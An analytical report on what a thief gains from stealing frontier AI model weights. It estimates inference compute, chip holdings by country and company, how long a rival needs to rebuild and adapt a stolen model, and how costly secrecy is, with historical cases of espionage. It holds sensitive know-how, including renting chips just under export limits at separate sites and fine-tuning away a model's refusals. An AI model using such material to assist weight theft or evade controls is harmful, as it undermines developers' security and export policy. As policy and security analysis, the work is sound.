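Suppose the thief wants to run 10,000 copies of the model at once, each on its own task and writing 50 tokens (about 38 words) a second. Together the copies would write 500,000 tokens a second, which takes 4,000 chips and costs about $70 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Many copies can share one set of weights in memory, so they don't need 25 chips each.

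Chips reach so little of their peak speed mainly because they read the weights from memory again for every token. Copies that share the weights use different parts of the model, so when there are many copies, the chips read nearly the whole file at each step. Fifty steps a second means reading 100 terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so 30 chips would be enough at full speed. But when Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real test runs, it found that chips achieved only about 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. The thief would therefore need groups of about 100 chips, with 250 copies sharing each group. Forty groups make 4,000 chips, the same total as before.

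Another check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips generates about 400,000 tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6, which uses about 32 billion parameters per token. The example model uses 12.5 times as many parameters per token, so a rack should generate about 32,000 tokens a second. The 10,000 copies would then need 16 racks, which have the same rated computing power as about 2,900 H100s.

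The thief needs more chips if the copies read much more than they write, as programming agents do. Chips are more efficient at reading than writing because they can process many tokens of input together. If each copy reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, and the chips run at 65 per cent of peak speed while reading (Epoch AI's fitted figure for arithmetic), the 10,000 copies need about 19,000 chips. The thief can reduce this number by reusing stored results when a copy rereads the same text.

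We assumed the example model's size, which we can't work out from its training compute. The same 5×10^26 FLOP could train a model with half as many active parameters on twice as much text, and that model would need about half as many chips to run.

### From hacking to mass use

The table uses 125 tokens a second per chip and leaves out the extra cost of reading long texts, except in the first row.

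| Use | Tokens per second | H100s | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hacking attempts a day, 100 million tokens each | 12,000 | About 100 | $1.8 million |
| 10,000 copies at 50 tokens a second | 500,000 | 4,000 | $70 million |
| One million heavy users | 12 million | 93,000 | $1.6 billion |
| One million very fast AI researchers | 670 million | 5.3 million | $93 billion |

The first row uses the token budget from AISI's simulated network attack. It probably overstates the computing needed, because it treats every token as new, whereas an agent mostly rereads text it has already processed. Even by this estimate, 13 servers are enough for a steady hacking campaign, and an intelligence service could easily buy that many.

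The estimate for heavy users is based on Meta's staff. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Serving ten million such users would take more than 900,000 chips.

The last row comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 500 words a second at the end of 2027. It estimates that this would take only 6 per cent of the company's computing, because it assumes much more efficient models. Running the example model at that scale would take 5.3 million H100s, more than three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

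### Where the value levels off

With too few chips to hold the model, the thief can't run it at a useful speed, and the weights are worth little unless it can sell them. Once it has enough, it will put its first chips on the tasks where the stolen model helps most. Each further chip adds less:

value per year = sum over tasks of (chips × 8,760 × extra worth per chip-hour)

A stolen model's extra value is the value of the work it does on a chip in an hour, minus the value of the work the best free model would do on the same chip in that time. The values per chip-hour in the table are invented.

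| Chips available | What the added chips do | Extra worth per chip-hour | Theft value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hacking | $20 | $18 million |
| 4,000 | Help with research | $3 | $120 million |
| 100,000 | Office work | $0.10 | $204 million |
| 1 million | Work a free model does equally well | $0 | $204 million |

Going from 100 chips to 4,000 multiplies the value of the stolen weights by about seven. Going from 4,000 to 100,000 less than doubles it, and more chips beyond that add nothing. For an AI developer, the value might level off much later, because research can use many copies of the model as well as chips for experiments.

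The table is for a thief that already has the chips. If the thief has to rent them, a task is worth doing only when the work is worth more than the rent. At $2 an hour, the office work might not be worth the rent.

A small developer could also run short of chips well before the value levels off. MiniMax's reported $141 million a year of R&D compute would pay for about 8,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, so running 10,000 copies of the example model would use half of those chips.

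### Who has the chips?

Analysts usually count different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines this as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
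| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The 4,000 chips in the earlier calculation are less than 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's figure is fairly solid, because the company disclosed its electrical capacity and an estimate based on its spending is nearly the same. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year.

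All these numbers will have grown since. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

The five developers together had about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of those were running.

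Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of it at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reported a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself.

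Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of high-end computing capacity at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound.

### What could China run a stolen model on?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip available to Chinese organisations, including those they rent in other countries.

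| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from how much computing Chinese models seem to need. Its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000.

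On paper, China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents could run seven million copies of the example model at 50 tokens a second. That total is larger than any single American developer's at the end of 2025, but it belongs to many companies, which already use it for other things.

Counting in H100-equivalents understates how useful some of these chips are for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, before sales stopped in April 2025. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, because each has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200. But the H20 reads its memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. In the earlier calculation, an H100 produced 125 tokens a second at only a tenth of its peak speed. An H20 would have to run at two-thirds of its own peak to match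 that. If it can, 4,000 H20s would be enough to run the 10,000 copies, or about one in every 370 that China bought.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to China, and in January 2026 the export-control agency BIS began to consider licences case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, which would increase ChinaTalk's total by more than a third. Forkast reports that in May the United States approved sales to ten large Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but that the deals stalled while the firms waited for Chinese regulators to clear them.

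**Chinese chips.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main shortage is of fast memory, which inference particularly needs. About half of Huawei's chips will use slower memory that suits reading text better than writing it. Only about 320,000 will be the 950DT, which is built for writing text and has about the same memory speed as an H100. Fourteen of the 144-gigabyte 950DTs could hold the example model, though the thief would also have to get it working on Huawei's software.

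**Rented chips** are the least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that from 31 May, BIS required licences for new purchases by any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary was based. This is an investor's summary, not an official source.

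The stricter rule of November 2026 limits large training runs much more than inference. The roughly 750 H100s it allows are far too few to train the example model but could run about 1,900 copies of it. Because the copies can work independently, a thief could also get 4,000 chips by renting just under the limit at each of six unconnected sites. But the thief would have to put the stolen weights on somebody else's computers, where the data centre's owner or an intelligence agency might find them.

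### If everyone has the same model

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that computing power would matter more once theft had given rivals equally good models. His post, *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, responded to people who thought DeepSeek's progress had narrowed the American lead.

Greenblatt expected China to steal American models if very powerful AI arrived soon. He also expected the United States to steal China's if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its weights private. He therefore saw DeepSeek's own models as weak evidence of which country would have the best AI, although a more competitive Chinese industry would probably need less time to adapt what it stole.

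He thought a model that made AI research labour ten times as fast would be easy to steal, because companies would be protected at best against level 3 attackers. A model that outperformed top human experts would be somewhat better protected, but a rival would probably still get it. He expected security to be good enough only for far more capable systems, partly because AI would help to improve it.

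If both sides have the same model, they differ in compute, adaptation time, and how well they use the model. Greenblatt considered compute the most important, since the AI itself can help with the other two. He concluded that export controls are especially important, but that they have to cover inference chips as well as try to prevent large training runs.

The H20 is a good example of what worried him. Its low arithmetic speed made it poor for training, but it could run a stolen model well. The H200 decision goes against his advice because it makes it legal to obtain chips that are good at both training and running models.

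His argument is strongest for work that needs very many copies, such as automated research. If each side ran the same model on all its chips, the United States would have about seven times as many copies as China, based on Epoch AI's national shares. That ratio hardly matters for a hacking campaign that needs 100 chips, and no plausible export control could keep a large state from getting that many. Compute may not decide a military contest, either. One commenter on his post asked who would win if one side had ten times the compute but only a fifth as many drones.

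### Does cheaper inference remove the limit?

The main objection is that a shortage of chips may not limit a thief for long, because running a model takes less and less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as much agent work. If the thief's chips improved at the same rate, work that took 4,000 H100s would take only about 2,300 H100-equivalents a year later.

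Software can also increase how much text a thief generates with the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

The thief can also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. Generating 100 billion tokens of training text with the example model would take 4,000 chips a little over two days and cost about $0.44 million. If the smaller model had a tenth of the active parameters, running the 10,000 copies would take about 400 chips instead of 4,000, though the smaller model would probably lack some of the original's abilities.

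These savings don't help a thief catch up with a leader that gets them too. If both sides halve the cost of each token, the one with seven times the computing power still runs seven times as many copies. The leader may gain more, since part of the improvement comes from new chips that a Chinese buyer can't easily get. However, Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed price of about $20,000, offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

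Cheaper tokens don't necessarily leave a thief with spare chips, either. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that global capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold. Demand is much harder to measure, but if it is growing faster than supply, the other uses for chips that run a stolen model are becoming more valuable.

Epoch AI reports much larger price falls, at least ninefold a year for a given level of performance, which would cut the 4,000 chips to about 440. But a thief can't get most of that saving by running old stolen weights. If someone publishes a newer, smaller model that is just as good, the thief can run it on fewer chips, and so can everyone else.

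## Can the rival's organisations make use of what they took?

An organisation with enough chips for a stolen model also needs the skill to get the model working on them. Researchers who study companies call this skill absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows about the subject. They cite a study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Companies learn in a similar way, so a company's own research both produces new knowledge and helps it use other people's. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see why an outside discovery matters, which Cohen and Levinthal call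 "lockout".

Some of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people pick it up through experience and can't fully write it down. Hiring someone who has it helps only slowly. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence of long delays before new technical staff fit into a company's work. An engineer hired from the victim might know why a certain kind of training run tends to fail, but would still have to learn how the thief's chips, software and teams work.

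Zahra and George's *Absorptive capacity* (2002) splits the concept into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to combine it with existing knowledge and use it. An intelligence service could be excellent at acquiring a weights file but poor at the later steps.

*Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity* (Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda, 2005) tested the distinction on 462 units of a financial services firm. Moving staff between jobs and linking different departments mainly improved potential capacity, while close ties between colleagues mainly improved realised capacity. An AI developer is a very different organisation, but the result suggests that hiring good engineers isn't enough if they rarely talk to the people who would use the model.

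### Rebuilding the model

A thief who has the weights but not the software must reconstruct the calculation that uses them. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said an attacker can't always work out the exact architecture from the weights.

The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* gives more detail on what a weights file reveals. The file normally lists the model's tables of numbers, with their sizes and often with informative names. A thief can probably work out the number and order of the layers from this list, but the file may not show every operation that happens between the tables.

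The thief can check a guess about the model's design by running ordinary text through the model and measuring how well it predicts the next token. Suppose ten design choices are unknown and each has five options. If the thief can test each choice separately, it needs at most 50 tests. If the model produces nonsense until all ten are right, the thief may have to try all 5^10 combinations, or nearly ten million. Real models probably fall in between, because some wrong choices make the output only a little worse.

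The thief could also end up with a damaged model and not realise it. It can check for damage by comparing the model's answers with those from the owner's paid service, but only if the owner has released the model.

One participant guessed that reconstruction would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. That range is too wide to use in an estimate. As a more useful example, the same participant said that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

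Participants also pointed out that someone who can steal the weights can very likely steal some of the code, and Banerjee expects such a thief to have taken many of the algorithmic secrets. A rival may therefore rarely have to start from the weights alone.

### How quickly do outsiders get a new model running?

New open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly organisations can put a model to use once they have its weights, because many receive the file at the same moment. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, supported K3 the same day. By 28 July, the communications company Telnyx (2026) was offering K3 to its customers.

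But much of the work was done before anyone could download the file. On 22 July, vLLM (2026) said its developers were already in the final stage of integration and testing with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. The hosting company Baseten used pre-release versions of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* calls adding a model to such programs "non-trivial".

Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes the case closest to a thief's. Umans wasn't in Moonshot's partner programme and had no advance briefing. It started from the public download on 27 July and was serving K3 the same day. However, its own systems were already running, and it relied on the K3 support that vLLM and SGLang released at the same time. The case therefore shows that an outsider can start serving a new model within a day once somebody else has written the software. None of these cases shows how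 long that software would take to write without the developer's help.

K3 was also harder to get running than most models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the design mixes 69 layers of a new kind with 24 of an older kind, and breaks most of the assumptions built into existing software. A stolen model with a more conventional design could take less time. A thief that only wants to make a few hacking attempts a day can also use software that is too slow and inefficient for a hosting company to offer to customers.

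### Moving the model to Huawei's chips

A Chinese thief may have to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which don't use Nvidia's software. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools in a bid to* reports a Huawei researcher's complaint that the company's software makes the chips difficult and unstable to use. It also reports that Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move training code written for Nvidia chips.

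Running models on Huawei's Ascend chips has become much easier, though. *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Huawei's statement that Ascend could run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the day the model was released. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports similarly fast support from Alibaba's cloud business.

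Huawei got K3.1 Pro running on its release day in November, as it had with K3. The updated model has a new way of selecting which earlier text to pay attention to. According to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026), the engineers started their analysis early and reused what they had learned from K3. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory well, but because both models ran on release day, we can't tell how much time the experience saved.

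In December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Adapting models to Chinese chips used to take a lot of time for slow returns, according to an observer in the state-run Global Times quoted in Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). Other Chinese organisations can now start from DeepSeek's work. However, some of DeepSeek's earlier tools run only on the newest Ascend chips, according to TechRadar, so a thief with older chips would benefit less.

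### Fine-tuning the model and putting it to work

Next, the thief may want to remove the model's refusals or train it for its own tasks. On K3's release day, LMSYS had a program called Miles ready for reinforcement learning on the model. Huawei had made less progress on training than on inference. It had only basic training functions working, on a version of K3 with some layers removed. This shows the code runs on Ascend, but not that anyone could train the full model there efficiently.

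Chinese companies already have practice turning a foreign model's answers into training material. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that companies had built software to automate distillation and used specialist workers to prepare the training material. They could use much of the same software and staff with a stolen model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that distillation has made development "significantly shorter" for these companies. If the allegation is true, it suggests they are very capable of using what they take.

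Finally, the thief has to connect the model to tools, such as a code editor or hacking software, and give it to people who know how to use it. There is little public evidence on how long this takes. A thief that plans ahead can do much of this work before the theft by building the tools around an open-weight model and training its staff with that model.

The table adds up the weeks each step takes in two invented cases. The weeks are guesses for illustration, and in both cases each step starts only when the one before it is finished.

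| Step | Code stolen too, Nvidia chips | Weights only, unusual design, Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the architecture and serving software | 1 week | 12 weeks |
| Adapt it to the chips | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Fine-tune it | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Connect it to tools | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Get people using it | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Total | 7 weeks | 30 weeks |

A rival six months behind gains about 4.4 months in the easier case but no time in the harder one, where adaptation takes almost seven months. Preparing the tools and staff in advance would cut adaptation in the harder case to 22 weeks, a gain of just under one month. AI could shorten every step, as Greenblatt expects, and an open-weight model can help write software before the stolen model runs.

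### Four kinds of thief

**A leading Chinese laboratory** has the most relevant knowledge. Moonshot designed K3, and DeepSeek runs its own models on Ascend chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China and that more and more of them are staying there. Such a laboratory could probably adapt a stolen model in one to three months, or less if it also had the code. It could also study the design and use the best parts in its next model.

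**A state agency without its own frontier laboratory** may be better at stealing the model than at running it. Umans' experience suggests that a few competent engineers can get the model running if public software already supports its design. If it doesn't, the agency needs help from a company or university. But the agency may already have hackers or analysts with a clear use for the model, so it could put the model to use quickly once it runs. The agency would find stolen research notes harder to use, because its staff might not recognise which ideas were new.

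**A competing firm** near the frontier has similar chips and engineers, and perhaps former employees of the victim. On technical ability alone, it could put the stolen work to use faster than the other three. But it makes its money from customers, and selling a stolen model risks a lawsuit like the one Motorola won against Hytera. The firm probably also has its own model that is nearly as good.

**A criminal group** is likely to have the most trouble with an unusual design. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that hackers can use an open-weight model, but DeepSeek had published everything they needed to run it.

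Open models may become less useful to criminals. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights. If other developers follow, a stolen model would have a greater advantage over the models criminals can download, and they would have a stronger reason to hire someone who could run it.

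### The cost of keeping the theft secret

A thief that wants to hide the theft can't use the model as freely as its owner. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm a state's diplomatic relations, and that developers might respond to a theft by tightening security. A thief may therefore avoid uses that would reveal the model, even profitable ones. If it sells access openly, the owner might recognise the model, and each private buyer might also expose the theft. It also can't ask vLLM's developers for help with an architecture that only the victim is supposed to know.

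Secrecy also limits who inside the organisation can learn from the theft. Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a few "gatekeepers" to bring in outside knowledge when a field is changing fast and nobody knows where the knowledge will be useful. They recommend exposing a broad range of people to it, but a secretive thief would restrict access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that dividing secrets among separate teams would slow down a developer protecting its own research, and a thief that divided them this way would face the same trade-off between secrecy and speed.

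In the earlier illustrative example, a rival that did research 1.5 times as fast for six months gained three months. If only a fifth of its researchers are allowed to use the stolen model, and the researchers work independently, total output rises by a tenth and the rival gains 0.6 months. The gain would be larger if the small group used the model to solve problems that were holding up everyone else.

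A laboratory might be able to use the theft more widely by training its own model on the stolen model's answers. Its employees and customers would then use the new model instead of the stolen weights. The owner might notice a resemblance between the two models, but ordinary distillation through a paid account could also explain it.

Stolen insights are probably easier to hide than stolen weights. A manager can suggest a stolen technique as their own, and colleagues can test it without knowing where it came from.

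### Does a more skilled thief gain more?

Skill has two opposite effects on theft value. A skilled rival gets a stolen model working sooner, but would also have built an equally good one sooner. A rival with little skill might never have built the model, but may take so long to adapt it that someone publishes an equal model in the meantime. In months,

months gained = the smaller of (time until the rival builds an equal model, time until it can download one) − adaptation time

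and the gain is zero if the result is negative. The table uses invented values. The six months for the leading Chinese laboratory is close to the gap of six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives between the best Chinese and American models. The last two columns show the gain if an equal open-weight model appears eight months after the theft, and if it takes three years.

| Rival | Would build its own after | Adaptation time | Gain, open model after 8 months | Gain, open model after 3 years |
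|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firm near the frontier | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Leading Chinese laboratory | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Smaller AI developer | 10 months | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| State agency without a laboratory | Never | 5 months | 3 months | 31 months |
| Criminal group | Never | 9 months | None | 27 months |

If a comparable open model is released after eight months, the smaller developer gains the most time from the theft. It is too far behind to match the stolen model quickly, but skilled enough to use it within three months. If every organisation could adapt the model in half the time, for example because the thieves also took the code, the smaller developer's gain would rise from five months to 6.5, and the criminal group would gain 3.5 months instead of nothing.

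If no open model appears for three years, the agency and the criminal group gain far more than the developers do. So whether a middling rival gains the most depends heavily on how soon a good substitute becomes available. For an ability no developer is willing to publish, such as advanced hacking, the weakest thief that can still run the model may gain the longest advantage.

A large laboratory can do more with each month it gains, so a shorter advantage can be worth more to it than a longer one is to a smaller developer. If a month is worth $50 million to the leading Chinese laboratory and $10 million to the smaller developer, the laboratory's four months are worth $200 million and the developer's five months are worth $50 million.

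## What do past thefts of technology show?

The adaptation times and gains in the last comparison are guesses. The outcomes of older thefts are known, and historians and economists have estimated how much some of them saved the thieves. Those estimates still depend on a judgement about what the thieves would have achieved without the stolen technology.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence while working at Los Alamos. The Soviet programme also had excellent physicists, led by Igor Kurchatov.

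Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a Communist Party official, that espionage had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, believes the secrets saved months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Fuchs, the Canadian-based spy Alan Nunn May and others together saved the Soviets about two years.

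American forecasts may be a poor baseline for measuring how much time spying saved the Soviets, because the forecasters were often badly wrong. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast that the Soviets would need five years, which puts their first bomb in 1951, two years later than the real one. In 1948, the physicist Arthur Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. According to Physics Today, the United States had very little information about the Soviet effort, so the two-year error may reflect American ignorance more than spying.

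The second Soviet bomb is better evidence of how much time the theft saved. Soviet scientists designed it themselves, and it was lighter and more powerful than the first. They tested it in September 1951. If they couldn't have tested a bomb any sooner without the American plans, the theft saved them two years, the time between the two tests. They might have finished their own design sooner if they hadn't had to copy the American bomb first, though building the copy probably taught them a lot.

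A bomb also needs plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, so

date of the first bomb = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready)

Some historians argue that plutonium production set the pace of the Soviet bomb project, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build an industry to process it. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, recalled Kurchatov saying that about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds captured in Germany had saved a year. If the plutonium was the last thing to be ready, the stolen bomb design saved effort and made a failed test less likely, but saved little time. Even then, stolen information about reactors could have saved time by making the plutonium available sooner.

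Historians broadly agree that spying helped, and disagree about whether it saved a few months or a couple of years.

### Copying the B-29

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. The next year, Stalin told the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to stop work on his own comparable bomber and copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and used the others for reference and flight training, according to The National Interest's *B-29 Bomber*.

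They had a perfect example to work from, but the copying still took 900 factories and research institutes. CBS News reports that workers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings. (The Warfare History Network gives 105,000 as the number of drawings, so one account has probably confused the two.)

Much of the difficulty in copying the B-29 came from its materials. Boeing had designed the plane in inches, but Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses. One-sixteenth of an inch, for example, is 1.59 millimetres. A 1.5-millimetre sheet would be weaker, and a 2-millimetre sheet would weigh a quarter more. The mills had to produce new gauges, and metallurgists had to reproduce unfamiliar alloys.

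The engineers didn't copy everything. They adapted the gun system to take a heavier Soviet cannon. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that the engines were a Soviet design, with cylinders similar to those of an American engine that Soviet factories already made under licence. Without that licence, the copy might have taken much longer.

The result, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* calls producing flyable replicas within two years of starting "impossible" speed, and says that Soviet regiments had more than 270 of the aircraft by 1950. But Boeing had also taken about two years to get from its prototype contract in 1940 to the B-29's first flight in 1942, so copying the aircraft was no faster than designing it had been. The time saved depends on how long Tupolev's own bomber would have taken, and because he abandoned it, there is no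 good estimate.

The Soviet copy, the Tu-4, was soon out of date. Boeing's B-47, a much faster jet bomber, first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4. The industrial gains lasted longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the project modernised the entire Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. An estimate of the copy's value based only on the Tu-4's development cost would leave out these gains.

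### East Germany's informants

The best statistical evidence comes from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Its foreign intelligence branch kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used it to estimate how the theft affected the East German economy.

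They matched 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors, using keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to each item. Then they tested whether sectors that received more information caught up faster with West Germany in total factor productivity, meaning the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. A draft of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), sets out the calculation, which in simplified form is

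change in the productivity gap over three years = ρ × (stolen items ÷ sector output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (gap at the start) + sector and year effects

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. Patent applications stand in for ordinary research. The draft estimates ρ, the effect of the stolen items, at −0.049. At that rate, a sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by an extra 7 per cent or so over the next three years.

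Glitz and Meyersson checked whether the Stasi had sent its informants to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. They repeated the calculation using only the flow of information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, and the estimated effect was somewhat larger. They also found no clear link between East German spying and productivity in 18 other developed countries, as we would expect if the stolen information, rather than some general trend, was responsible.

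In the published version, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower in the end without espionage. Espionage therefore made it about 15 per cent higher, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The draft had found an effect of about 6 per cent, worth 4.6 billion euros. The same two economists more than doubled their estimate using the same archive, so even this unusually good evidence shows only roughly how large the gain was.

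Either figure is large compared with the cost of the spying. According to the branch's last head, its operational budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. This comparison leaves out the theft's effect on East Germany's own research.

In Glitz and Meyersson's draft, East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with a drop equal to about half the average East German patenting rate. Patent counts may exaggerate the fall in research, because a factory couldn't honestly patent a stolen West German invention as new. When Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies, the country did more of its own research, which offset roughly a quarter of the productivity loss from going without stolen information.

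Most of the stolen material seems to have been of little use. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and the draft attributes most of the benefit to those items. Low-rated items also seemed to help, though, so the ratings may not be very reliable. The effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West German productivity as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. In that bottom quarter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, which holds that using outside knowledge requires related knowledge of one's own.

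The gains also faded. In the draft's estimates, when a sector was 10 per cent more productive than usual, it grew about 5 percentage points less over the next three years. Some of that may be measurement error, since a sector whose productivity was overestimated one year will appear to slow down afterwards. But the slower growth suggests that, without the thefts, East Germany would have made up part of the shortfall by other means.

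Historians are less positive about the programme. Kristie Macrakis argued that it ultimately failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and stealing drew resources away from research. Evidence from computing supports both views. About two-thirds of the items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment, yet West Germany's productivity lead in that sector grew from 4.8 times East Germany's level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The draft estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson calling espionage "a way to keep up", but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

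### Can a state still copy a fighter jet?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become much harder to copy. They say the complexity of military technology has grown exponentially, so that imitation "no longer saves time or money". Many scholars had assumed that a country behind the leader could catch up cheaply by imitating it. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli contrast their argument with a warning from Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, that cyberespionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

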